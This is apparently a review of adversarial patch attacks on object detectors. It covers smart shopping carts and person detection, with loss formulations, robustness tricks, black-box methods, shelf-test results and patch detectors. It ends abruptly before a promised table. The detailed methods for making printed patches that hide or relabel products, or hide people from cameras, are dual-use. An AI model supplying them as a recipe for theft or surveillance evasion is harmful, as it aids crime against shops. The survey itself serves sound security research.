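# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors, and whether explanations help to detect them

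## Object detectors, printed patches and explanations

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, usually printed and placed somewhere in a scene, that an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model err. A common target is the object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names it. *X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who sticks a printed square on an expensive bottle of wine and puts the bottle in a smart shopping cart, which uses a camera and an object detector to work out the bill. The object detector still draws a box around the bottle but labels it "milk", and the customer pays for milk. The paper introduces a patch detector, also called X-Detect, which is a separate system that decides whether an image contains an adversarial patch. Unlike most patch detectors, it also shows reasons for its alerts.

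Such carts exist, though the business is uncertain. Instacart's Caper Cart was running in more than 100 cities in 15 US states by the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Carts Know What You Almost Bought* (2026). In October 2026 Instacart gave the cart up because too few retailers were adopting it, as TechRadar's *It's the end of the aisle for smart AI trolleys at Morrisons* reported. Amazon's Dash Cart remains, and the Belgian chain Colruyt has tested its own cart, according to RetailDetail's *Instacart abandonne son caddie intelligent*. The Caper Cart had certified scales as well as cameras. A patch changes the camera's picture but not the weight, so if a cart checks the weight against the recognised product, the customer in the wine example has to disguise the bottle as a cheap product of about the same weight.

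### What an object detector outputs

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of YOLO v2, an early member of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. The model lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes per image. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its centre, width and height, one is the objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object, and the other 80 are class scores, one for each kind of object the model can recognise.

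Nearly all the candidate boxes cover background, and two steps cut them down to a usable list. The first multiplies each box's objectness score by its highest class score and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold. A box with objectness 0.9 and a "wine" score of 0.8 gets 0.72 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If a patch lowers its objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24 and the box is discarded. Eykholt and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 in their experiments, while Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7. A higher threshold removes more spurious boxes, but it also loses more real objects and makes it easier for an attacker to hide one.

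After thresholding, one bottle often still has several boxes around it. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Many implementations do this separately for each class. A "milk" box then does not delete a "wine" box in the same place, so an attacker who wants only milk on the bill has to get rid of the wine box too.

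One-stage object detectors, such as YOLO, predict boxes and classes together in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first run a small network that proposes regions likely to contain something, then classify each region and refine its box. Two-stage detectors set early standards for accuracy but run more slowly. The difference matters less to an attacker, because YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN both compute an objectness score and class scores. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, identify these as the quantities that a patch attacks.

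Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, train their model to give a single box per object, so it needs no non-maximum suppression. They note that most object detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it. Recent YOLO versions have also dropped the separate objectness score and give each box only class scores, so an attack written to lower objectness needs a new objective against them.

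### Patches and whole-image perturbations

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to make a model err, began with changes too small for a person to notice. In these attacks, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, giving x + δ, and may change every pixel, but only slightly, for example by no more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. In a patch attack, the attacker instead replaces a small area of the image with any content p, giving (1 − m)·x + m·p, where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.

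Only the patch is much use to a shopper, who controls just what is in front of the lens. A whole-image perturbation assumes that the attacker controls the picture on its way from the camera to the model, as Eykholt and colleagues point out. Object detectors also resist tiny pixel changes better than image classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). *PBCAT* (2025) gives a further reason why work on object detectors concentrates on physical attacks, which is that the models already run in many security-critical places.

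The drawback for the attacker is that people can see the patch. Early patches tend to be garish, high-contrast squares, so some attackers compute naturalistic patches, which are constrained to look like ordinary pictures. The test collection in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes patches that resemble dogs and cartoons. Other attackers spread the pattern over a whole object, such as a car's paintwork or a coat with a repeating print, so that it works from more angles.

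### What the attacker wants

Na and colleagues sort patch attacks by their aim. A hiding attack makes an object vanish from the output. The attacker has to lower the score of every box on the object below the threshold, since one remaining box is enough to put the bottle on the bill. A creating attack makes a non-existent object appear by raising objectness and one class score together. In a shop, it would corrupt the stock count or trigger an unearned discount. An altering attack keeps the box and changes the label, as with the wine sold as milk. They consider this the hardest of the aims they list. The patch has to suppress the true class and raise the wanted class from a score near zero without disturbing the box.

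Other authors name these attacks differently, and confusing the terms can reverse the meaning of a result. Hofman and colleagues use "creation attack" for an altering attack and "illusion" for a creating attack. Eykholt and colleagues use "creation attack" for an attack that makes a model report stop signs that are not there.

| Work | An object vanishes | A non-existent object appears | The label changes, the box stays |
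|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | hiding | creating | altering |
| Hofman and colleagues | disappearance or hidden | illusion | creation |
| Eykholt and colleagues | disappearance | creation | no name |
| Zheng and colleagues | hiding | appearing | no name |
| Wang and colleagues | hiding | no name | altering |

The pair "hiding" and "appearing" is older than the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues: *NaturalAE* (2020) credits it to Zhao and colleagues.

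### What the attacker knows

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers' knowledge separately from their goals and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker is assumed to know everything about the target object detector, including its internal weights, and can therefore calculate exactly how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's outputs at most. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists DPatch, an early patch against object detectors, as white-box and presents its own method as black-box. This method, PatchBandit, improves a patch by querying the model repeatedly. An attacker who cannot query the model can still compute a patch on another model and hope that it transfers to the target.

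Hofman and colleagues distinguish several levels of attacker knowledge, from full knowledge of the target model to none. Their "gray-box" attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. The "model-specific" attacker knows only which algorithm it uses, for example Faster R-CNN, and the "model-agnostic" attacker knows nothing about it. In their physical tests, with patches computed on one model and tried on others, 80% of the attacks succeeded with full knowledge and 28% with none.

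Their list also includes the adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence as well as the target model. They rank it highest on the same scale, but knowing the defence is separate from knowing the model. A thief could read a published description of a patch detector without knowing which object detector the shop runs. Wang and colleagues make the harshest assumption on both counts, giving their attacker the object detector and the defence's code and data. Some useful knowledge needs no special access, such as the colour of a cheap product, which any shopper can see and which Na and colleagues use in their creating and altering patches.

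### How studies keep score

Average precision (AP) summarises how completely and how accurately an object detector finds one class of object. A box usually counts as right if its label is correct and its IoU with a hand-drawn box is at least 0.5, a convention written AP@0.5. Suppose a set of images contains four bottles of wine, and the detector reports four "wine" boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong and right. For each bottle found, precision is the share of boxes down to that point in the list that are right, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed bottle contributes 0, so AP, the average over the four bottles, is 0.69. If a patch hides the bottle with the most confident box, the list becomes right, wrong, right, the precisions become 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, and AP falls to 0.42.

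Many papers multiply AP by 100, and most average it over classes and call the result mAP. Na and colleagues also average over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, which is stricter. They find that mAP does not distinguish well between the aims of attacks, since a creating attack can make the detector report many products that are not in the cart while it still detects the real ones.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their aim, and each study defines the cases and the aim for itself. For a hiding attack, Na and colleagues count objects that disappear. For an altering attack, they also require the attacker's chosen object to appear, so the two rates are not comparable even within their study. Eykholt and colleagues count video frames. A patch that works in 85% of frames leaves the right label in the other 15%, and whether that is enough to catch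 a thief depends on how the cart combines frames.

Patch detectors need different measures. The true positive rate is the share of patched scenes that a patch detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean scenes that it flags. For example, if a patch deceives the object detector in 80 of 100 patched scenes, the attack success rate is 80%. If the patch detector flags 72 of those 80 scenes, 5 of the 20 in which the patch failed, and 3 of 100 clean scenes, its false positive rate is 3%. Its true positive rate is 77% over all patched scenes but 90% over the successful attacks alone. Hofman and colleagues count only the successful attacks. That is defensible, since a failed patch does the shop no harm, but it makes their rates hard to compare with those of a study that counts every patch.

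A detector that catches more attacks also tends to flag more clean scenes. One component of X-Detect, used alone in the white-box test, flagged 98% of the successful attacks and 30% of clean scenes, while a combination of components flagged 92% of the attacks and no clean scenes. For a shop, the false positive rate probably matters more, because hardly any customers carry patches. If ten of 10,000 carts contain a working patch, the patch detector from the example catches nine of them but also flags about 300 of the other 9,990, so only about 3% of its alerts are correct.

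Some defences go beyond raising an alert and try to mask the patch so that the object detector works again. Zheng and colleagues found that how accurately such a defence locates the patch is a poor guide to how well it protects the object, and they recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object instead.

### Explanations and what people claim for them

With 300 honest customers flagged for every nine thieves, someone has to check each alert before accusing anybody, and Hofman and colleagues think explanations can help with this. Patch detectors offer several kinds. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. For the wine bottle, it might highlight the printed square. Other systems show or use example images. X-Detect shows a stored picture of the product that the item most resembles, with lines joining the matching points, and *A Unified,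 Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* describes a system that learns prototypical parts, which are typical image fragments that it compares with a new image. Some explanations are written reasons, such as that the bottle's shape and label fit a wine but the object detector reports milk.

Advocates of such explanations make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that explanations improve detection. This could be true even if no person ever looked at them, since a program could raise an alert whenever a saliency map is concentrated on one small area. The evidence would be a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate, compared with the same system without the explanation.

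Another claim is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what caused the output. A saliency map can be checked directly by covering the highlighted area and running the model again. If the model still outputs "milk", the map highlighted the wrong area. Matched images have an advantage here, because X-Detect uses the matches it displays to decide which product the component reports. However, they explain only why the patch detector classified the item as wine, not why the object detector output "milk".

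Guards at the door need explanations that help them decide whether to accept an alert. The standard is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Testing this requires people, a mixture of correct and false alerts, and a comparison group who get the alerts without explanations. A faithful explanation can fail such a test, for instance if it highlights the correct square centimetre of a label but the guard doesn't know what to make of it. An unfaithful explanation can do worse by making every alert more convincing, so that staff accept more of the nine correct alerts but also more of the 300 false ones.

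## How a patch is computed and made to survive printing

An attacker computes a patch in much the same way as a neural network is trained, but keeps the model's weights fixed and uses the optimiser to adjust the patch's pixels until the model's output is wrong. Most early work on patches assumed white-box access to the model.

### The optimisation loop

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how to compute a patch that a person holds in front of the body so that an object detector misses them. The patch starts as random pixel values. The attacker runs the target model on a set of photographs to detect people, and pastes the patch onto each detected person at the same place relative to the box. The model then processes the altered photographs, and a loss function combines its scores for the people it still detects into one number, which is high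 while the patch is failing. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the direction in which to change each pixel to lower that number. The attacker shifts the pixels slightly in that direction, pastes the new patch into the next batch of photographs and repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling.

The target model supplies the bounding boxes, so the attacker doesn't have to label the photographs. The attacker could use footage from the targeted camera, and Thys and colleagues presume that a patch computed on it would work better than a general one.

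The starting image seems to have little effect on the finished patch. Na and colleagues computed altering patches for 21 snack products, starting from a grey square, from noise, and from noise in the average colour of the product they wanted the model to report. All three versions ended up with similar colours and shapes, and their success rates were between 24% and 26%. The coloured noise needed about 86 passes through the training images, against 127 for plain noise and 140 for grey, so knowing the product's average colour mainly saved computing time.

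### Surviving the printer and the camera

An attacker cannot choose the angle, distance and light in which the camera will see the patch. The loop therefore rotates and rescales the patch at random before pasting it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. This method, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, is called expectation over transformations (EOT), because it lowers the average loss over many views instead of the loss in one. Suppose one patch gives the wine bottle a score of 0.1 from the front and 0.8 at an angle, while another gives it 0.4 in both views. The averages are 0.45 and 0.40, so the loop keeps the second patch, which hides the bottle in both views if the detection threshold is 0.5.

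Zheng and colleagues give a general objective for such patches. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

E[ L( f( A(p, x, t) ) ) ] + λ · TV(p)

A(p, x, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in after transformation t, f is the object detector, and L is the loss on its scores. E is the average over all images and transformations. Because the average covers many images, the result is a universal patch, which should also work on scenes outside the training set. The last term, total variation, penalises rough patterns, and λ sets its weight.

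Total variation takes the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right, squares and adds them, takes the square root, and sums the results over all pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.5 and 0.6 adds 0.1 to the sum, while a white pixel with two black neighbours adds 1.41. Penalising total variation pushes the optimiser towards larger, smoother blobs of colour, which a slightly blurred camera image preserves better than single-pixel noise.

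Many attacks add a non-printability score, which Thys and colleagues took from work on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. The score sums each pixel's distance to the closest colour in a list of colours that a printer can produce. A pixel that the printer can match adds nothing, and a bright green pixel whose closest printable colour is 0.2 away adds 0.2.

The two penalties and the random transformations only roughly model paper, ink, light and lenses. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports printing patches, filming them from a drone and finding no frame in which they worked as intended.

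### Losses for hiding, creating and altering

The smoothness and colour terms are the same whatever the attacker wants, but the loss on the scores depends on the aim, and some aims are harder to achieve than others. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that the object detector gives the wine bottle an objectness of 0.9 and a "wine" score of 0.95. Their product is 0.855, well above a threshold of 0.5, so the system adds wine to the bill.

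For a hiding attack, Na and colleagues minimise the highest product of objectness and class score among the boxes on the object. If a box on a bottle has a "wine" score of 0.95, lowering its objectness to 0.5 is enough to make the model discard it, because the product is then 0.475. If another box on the same bottle has a product of 0.7, that is now the highest, so the optimiser lowers it next.

It is less clear which score the attacker should push down. Thys and colleagues tried all the options on YOLO v2 and counted how many of the people it had found in clean photographs it still reported:

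| What the loss minimised | People still reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a patch of random noise) | 87% |
| Class score only | 78% |
| Objectness times class score | 39% |
| Objectness only | 26% |

Patches that minimised the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One that minimised the product of the class and objectness scores came to resemble a teddy bear, which is one of the model's classes. Na and colleagues got the best results by minimising the product, on both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. When they minimised a single score, objectness worked better against YOLO v5 and the class score worked better against Faster R-CNN, perhaps because Faster R-CNN examines each proposed region again in its second stage.

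For a creating attack, the loss is 1 minus the highest product of objectness and the score of the class the attacker wants. An empty corner of the cart might have an objectness of 0.05 and a "milk" score of 0.02. Raising only the objectness to 0.9 gives a product of just 0.018, so both scores have to rise. Raising them to 0.8 and 0.7, for example, gives 0.56. Optimization starts slowly because the gradient for each score is proportional to the other score, and both are close to zero.

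An altering attack must leave the box unchanged, so its loss contains only class scores. Na and colleagues add the highest score among the unwanted classes to twice the shortfall of the wanted class, which is 1 minus its score. With "wine" at 0.95 and "milk" at 0.01, the loss is 0.95 + 2 × 0.99 = 2.93. If the patch only lowers "wine" to 0.3, the wine box disappears, because the box score of 0.9 times 0.3 is 0.27, which is below the threshold. The loss is still 2.28, because the bottle is hidden but not detected as milk. The patch must also raise the "milk" score to at least about 0.56, since 0.9 × 0.56 just passes the threshold. With "milk" at 0.7, the loss falls to 0.9 and the attack works.

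Na and colleagues doubled the weight of the second term because they found it hard to raise the wanted class's score from near zero. Even so, in digital tests on YOLO v5 their altering patches succeeded on only about 18% of snacks, while their hiding patches succeeded on 91%. Some altering patches that failed in front of a real camera still stopped the detector from finding the product, as in the halfway state of the wine example.

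An added loss helps with creating and altering attacks by comparing the patch's colours with those of the wanted product. It raised success from 16.5% to 18% for altering snacks and from 44% to 48% for creating fruit. These gains are small, but the attacker needs only a photograph of the packaging to get them.

### From classifiers to object detectors

The loop was first applied to image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits the idea of a trained patch to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They trained a patch to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen class over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana correctly with 97% confidence, but with their printed sticker added it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.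 A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was far less effective. They did not optimise for printable colours, and they suggest this may be why the sticker fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled much of the picture.

Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to label such a sticker a toaster and still detect the other objects correctly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, and the model still recognised everything in the scene. A classifier gives one answer per image, but Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions, so a patch that changes the result in one region leaves the others unaffected.

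DPatch, the alternative from Liu and colleagues, attacks the boxes and the classes together. They treat the patch as the only object in the picture, with a class of the attacker's choice, and adjust it until the model's training loss for that answer is low. The candidate regions then concentrate on the patch, and the model misses the other objects. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels in a corner lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 0.98 with "tv" as its class, but only to about 25 with "bike". They tested DPatch only on digital images.

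Thys and colleagues used the loop to attack person detection in April 2019. Earlier physical attacks on object detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike and have an obvious place for a sticker. People differ in clothes, size and pose, so Thys and colleagues trained the patch on photographs of many real people instead of transforming a single image. They combined the objectness loss with the smoothness and printability terms. Their evidence from real footage is qualitative. They reported that a printed patch about 40 cm wide worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position.

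Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that DPatch's optimiser did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The finished patch could therefore contain colours darker than black or brighter than white, which no printer or image file can reproduce. DPatch became much weaker when they enforced this range and varied the patch's position, size and lighting. Their own attack has a simpler objective, which is to raise the model's ordinary training loss on the objects actually in the image.

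| mAP of YOLO v3 | Confidence threshold 0.001 | Confidence threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, valid colours only | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, valid colours only | 13.8 | 7.2 |

Lee and Kolter summarise their result as a fall in mAP from 55.4 to single digits, but the clean and attacked scores use different thresholds. With matching thresholds, mAP fell by about three quarters at the low one and more than four fifths at the high one. Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch performs poorly because a model can satisfy DPatch's objective by detecting the patch, with little penalty for also detecting everything else.

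Their patch does not have to touch the objects it hides. They mention a sign on the pavement that would hide pedestrians and cars from a self-driving car, and in principle one patch on the side of a shopping cart could hide several products. In a webcam test with a patch on ordinary printer paper, the effect was weaker on distant objects, and the patch failed to suppress some confident detections.

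### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

All these methods let the optimiser choose any pixels, and the result usually looks like a garish abstract painting. To make a patch look natural, the attacker limits the search to images that an image generator can produce. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The paper's main generator makes a 128-by-128-pixel image of, for example, a dog from 120 numbers. The loop is the same as before, except that the gradient passes through the generator and changes those 120 numbers instead of the image's 49,152 colour values.

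A generator produces realistic pictures only from numbers close to those used in its training, so Hu and colleagues cap how far each number may move from zero. A looser cap makes the patch more effective but the dog less realistic. They consider this trade-off unavoidable because object detectors have learned from large datasets to ignore natural variation. Limiting the search also leaves less room to make the patch robust. Training with random rotation lowered the detector's average precision (AP) from 13.4 to 10.2 when the tests included rotation, but it made the patch weaker when shown upright, raising AP from 8.7 to 15.1. Training with all six of their transformations gave an AP of 60 in tests that included all six, barely better for the attacker than the 63 without such training.

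In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step and follows a text prompt. In each round, they added a moderate amount of noise to the current patch and let the model remove it under the same prompt. They then pasted the result onto photographs of people and carried the gradient back through the noise removal. The added noise gave the optimiser new directions to try, while the prompt kept the picture close to a dog or a cat. Without the prompt, the patch lost its natural look.

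The diffusion patch is a weaker attack than the patch of Thys and colleagues. On a scale where YOLO v2 scores 100 on clean photographs, it scored 11.6 with the diffusion patch and 2.7 with theirs. An unoptimised generated picture left it at 63, so most of the diffusion patch's effect came from optimisation.

Lin and colleagues also asked 114 people whether patches looked natural. Their own patches got 69% of the votes, those of Hu and colleagues 14%, and that of Thys and colleagues 3%. Hu and colleagues had earlier surveyed two different groups of 24 people, and their own patches scored between 62.5% and 75%. Each team's method did well in its own surveys, so the percentages probably depend heavily on which other pictures were shown and how the question was asked.

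Newer diffusion methods differ in where they make the change in the generator. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists one that lets the attacker customise the patch's style and another that changes the frequencies of the model's internal representation. Naturalistic patches tend to get past patch detectors trained on garish patches.

### Attacks without the model's weights

A shopper is unlikely to have a copy of the cart's object detector. The simplest workaround is to compute the patch on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and rely on the patch transferring to the cart's detector. Results vary widely. Liu and colleagues reported that a DPatch computed on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.7, but those patches had the invalid colours that Lee and Kolter criticised. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well from YOLO v2 to Faster R-CNN.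 Hu and colleagues computed a naturalistic patch on three YOLO versions together, but it left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 61 and was no more effective than a plain grey square.

The attacker can also make the patch less dependent on the details of one surrogate. T-SEA, an attack that Zheng and colleagues include in their benchmark, does this by distorting the training images, randomly perturbing the surrogate's layers and cutting pieces out of the patch during training. The optimiser then has to find a pattern that works on many slightly different versions of the model, much as EOT requires one that works in many views.

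An attacker who can submit images to the target model may instead train a shadow model to imitate it. They collect the boxes that the target returns, treat them as correct answers and train their own model on them. They then have full access to the imitation and can run the ordinary loop. Na and colleagues compared this with plain transfer, using YOLO v5 as the target and random noise as the control:

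| Success against YOLO v5, digital, patches started from noise | Hiding snacks | Altering snacks | Hiding fruit | Altering fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no optimisation | 34% | 0.1% | 39% | 0.8% |
| Transfer from Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.5% | 55% | 1.3% |
| Shadow model | 72% | 5% | 62% | 10% |

The shadow model was clearly better, but it was a larger version of YOLO v5, while the surrogate in the transfer test was Faster R-CNN. Part of the gain may therefore come from the shadow model's similar architecture to the target rather than from the target's outputs. Without the weights, altering remained difficult with either model.

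An attacker can also improve the patch without a surrogate, by querying the target directly. The target must return confidence scores so that the attacker can see whether a small change made the patch slightly better. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) uses such queries to search a GAN's inputs, without gradients, for a naturalistic patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (June 2026) reports that the *Patch of Invisibility* attack takes about 110,000 queries.

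That study's own method, PatchBandit, tries to use fewer queries by choosing the patch's position and size as well as its pixels. It begins with a small random patch and a grid of possible positions. A simple statistical model uses features such as overlap with the object and local texture to predict how promising each position is. The attack sometimes tries positions where the prediction is uncertain, to learn more. At the chosen position, it queries the target with many random variations of the patch and moves the pixels towards the variations that lowered the score most. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

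PatchBandit's attack counts as a success if the score of the image's most confident class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. The score is measured on the plain image, without averaging over transformations. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLO v5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLO v5 and YOLOS and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. A more conspicuous fixed patch, covering 14.8% of the image, succeeded on 71% of images with YOLO v5 and needed about an eighth of the queries.

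Some of the study's claims are less well supported than these results. It gives the median number of queries for YOLO v5 as 1,079 in one place and 49 in another, and for Faster R-CNN as 177 and 8. The ratio is about 22 both times, so the smaller figures probably count rounds of about 22 queries each. The study claims to need more than 1,000 times fewer queries than the 110,000 for Lapid and colleagues, but 1,079 is only about 100 times fewer. The comparison is also uneven, because Lapid and colleagues use their queries to make one reusable patch, whereas PatchBandit starts again for every image. The study calls placement a key factor in efficiency, yet a version without the position features did slightly better on YOLO v5, at 78.9%, and about equally well on Faster R-CNN.

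The printed test used four photographs of bottles. YOLO v5 classified the bottle as a chair in one and as a television in another. In the other two it still detected a bottle but put the box in the wrong place. Its confidence in one of these was 0.81, high enough for the bottle to be billed.

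## Measured attacks in shops and in front of surveillance cameras

### A mock-up of an unmanned store

Na and colleagues tested their patches on a mock-up of an unmanned store as well as in digital images. They put real snack packets and realistic models of fruit on a shelf and pointed a webcam at it. They trained their object detectors on 1,676 photographs of 21 snacks and 1,550 photographs of 10 kinds of fruit. Both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN scored an mAP above 99 on clean test images.

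In the shelf tests, the researchers attacked only YOLO v5, using patches computed with its weights. They chose five products for each kind of attack. For creating and altering attacks, they also chose five target classes, the products they wanted the model to report. They filmed 150 consecutive frames per case, about five seconds of video, and varied the lighting, viewing angle and printed patch size. The success rate is the share of frames in which the attack achieved its aim.

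| Success against YOLO v5 | Noise patch, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding snacks | 34% | 91% | 69.1% |
| Creating snacks | 0.3% | 33–35% | 24.0% |
| Altering snacks | 0.1% | 18% | 10.1% |
| Hiding fruit | 39% | 91–95% | 77.6% |
| Creating fruit | 0.6% | 45–48% | 44.6% |
| Altering fruit | 0.8% | 21–23% | 10.2% |

Most attacks were weaker on the shelf than in digital tests, and altering attacks were about half as strong. The comparison is rough because the digital averages cover every target class, while the shelf averages cover only five.

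The noise patches are controls, because any sticker covers part of the product and that alone can confuse a model. In the digital tests against Faster R-CNN, a square of random noise hid 66% of the snacks and 70% of the fruit. Optimised patches hid 74% to 82% of the snacks, so most of that success came from covering the product. On the shelf, noise had almost no effect on YOLO v5, which still correctly named the one snack with a noise patch in 146 of the 150 frames and the one fruit in 148. The shelf results for hiding therefore seem to come almost entirely from the optimisation, although one control product in each group is weak evidence.

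Success rates for creating and altering varied widely between target classes. In the digital tests, creating attacks made the detector report the easiest fruit in every image and the easiest snack in 79%. The best altering targets reached 53% for snacks and 59% for fruit, roughly three times the average. On the shelf, some targets never worked, while three snacks and three fruits worked as creating targets on most of the objects. An average of 10% for altering is therefore closer to one patch in ten working all the time, which is worse for the shop, than to every patch changing the label in 15 of 150 frames.

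The same target classes tended to be vulnerable in both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Na and colleagues suspect this is because models learn fragile cues, meaningless to people, from the training photographs. If so, a thief could use their own model to find out which products make good disguises. A shop could run the same attacks first and watch those products more closely, as Na and colleagues recommend.

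They also measured whether the false boxes had a plausible size. When a creating patch overlapped a real product, the model drew a box about as large as a product. When the patch lay on an empty part of the shelf, the box was hardly bigger than the patch. A shop could therefore treat a detection as suspicious if its box is much too small for the product it is labelled as.

Hiding a snack from the detector in 69% of 150 frames leaves it detected in about 46. A checkout system would still charge for the snack if it required detection in only a few frames, but not if it required a majority. Na and colleagues did not model the billing step, but they argue that even occasional errors cost a shop money because staff have to resolve them.

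### Attacking the shop without its model

All the shelf results assume that the attacker has the detector's weights. Na and colleagues tested attackers without the weights only in digital images, again with YOLO v5 as the target. Patches transferred from Faster R-CNN hid up to 55.7% of the fruit but created or altered products in only about 1% of cases, and in at most 4.4% for the three easiest target classes.

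Shadow models, which imitate the target, did much better:

| Digital success with a shadow model | All target classes | Three easiest target classes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating snacks | 11–12% | 33% |
| Creating fruit | 21% | 45% |
| Altering snacks | 5–6% | 14% |
| Altering fruit | 9–10% | 26% |

A shopper sees only a running bill, not the boxes needed to train a shadow model, so this attack looks more realistic for an insider, or for anyone able to buy the same checkout software, than for an ordinary customer. The rates would presumably also fall once the patches were printed, as they did for the white-box patches.

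Attacks on automatic checkout are a few years older than this. Aishan Liu and colleagues published *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* in 2020, and Jiakai Wang, Liu and two others followed it with a second attack in 2021. According to Na and colleagues, the 2021 attack starts from the textures of images that are difficult for the model, then optimises the patch so that the model's attention map, which shows which parts of the image the model weights most heavily, differs as much as possible from the map for the clean image. The team tried its patches on Taobao and JD.com, two large Chinese shopping platforms. Most patch studies don't test commercial systems, but recognising products in customers' photographs is quite different from recognising them with a camera over a cart. Na and colleagues class this earlier work as mostly hiding attacks.

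Hiding works best, but it leaves a bottle in the cart that is not on the bill, and a scale or a glance from a member of staff is enough to reveal it. Altering the label is the most useful attack for paying less, because the bill then has the right number of items and, if the thief has chosen well, the right weight. It was also the hardest attack to carry out against YOLO v5, except with patches transferred from Faster R-CNN, where creating and altering both nearly always failed. The thief also has to find a cheap product of the right weight among the classes for which the patch works.

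Success rates can be higher than 10%, though. Hofman and colleagues report 80% success against a smart cart when the attacker knows the model. According to Na and colleagues, Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors in its cashierless stores with ordinary cameras in 2023 to save money. Without those extra checks, a successful hiding attack is enough for theft.

### Hiding people from person detection

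A person in front of a surveillance camera also only needs to go undetected. In digital tests, the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues hid about three quarters of the people from YOLO v2.

A shirt is easier to carry than a rigid board, but it folds as its wearer moves, which distorts the pattern. *Adversarial T-shirt* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models these folds during training with thin-plate splines, a mathematical way to bend an image smoothly. Against YOLO v2, the shirt succeeded in 74% of digital cases and 57% of physical ones. The best earlier physical method reached 18% in the paper's comparison.

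Both of those attacks were mainly aimed at one old model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) presents TriPatch, an attack designed to make patches that carry over between models. It adds two terms to the usual loss on the model's confidence. One penalises boxes that line up with the real pedestrian, and the other penalises overlap among the most confident boxes. Yan, Hu and colleagues say that the overlap term makes non-maximum suppression delete more boxes, but suppression deletes boxes that overlap, so pushing them apart should preserve them. If the term helps, it is probably because it also includes the product of the boxes' confidences, and minimising it lowers them.

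The TriPatch paper compares TriPatch with T-SEA and with AdvPatch, which appears to be the hand-held patch of Thys and colleagues. It reports patches computed on eight object detectors, seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, with each patch tested on all eight. It treats a model's output on the unpatched photographs as correct, so every model starts at an mAP of 100. The results below are for INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs.

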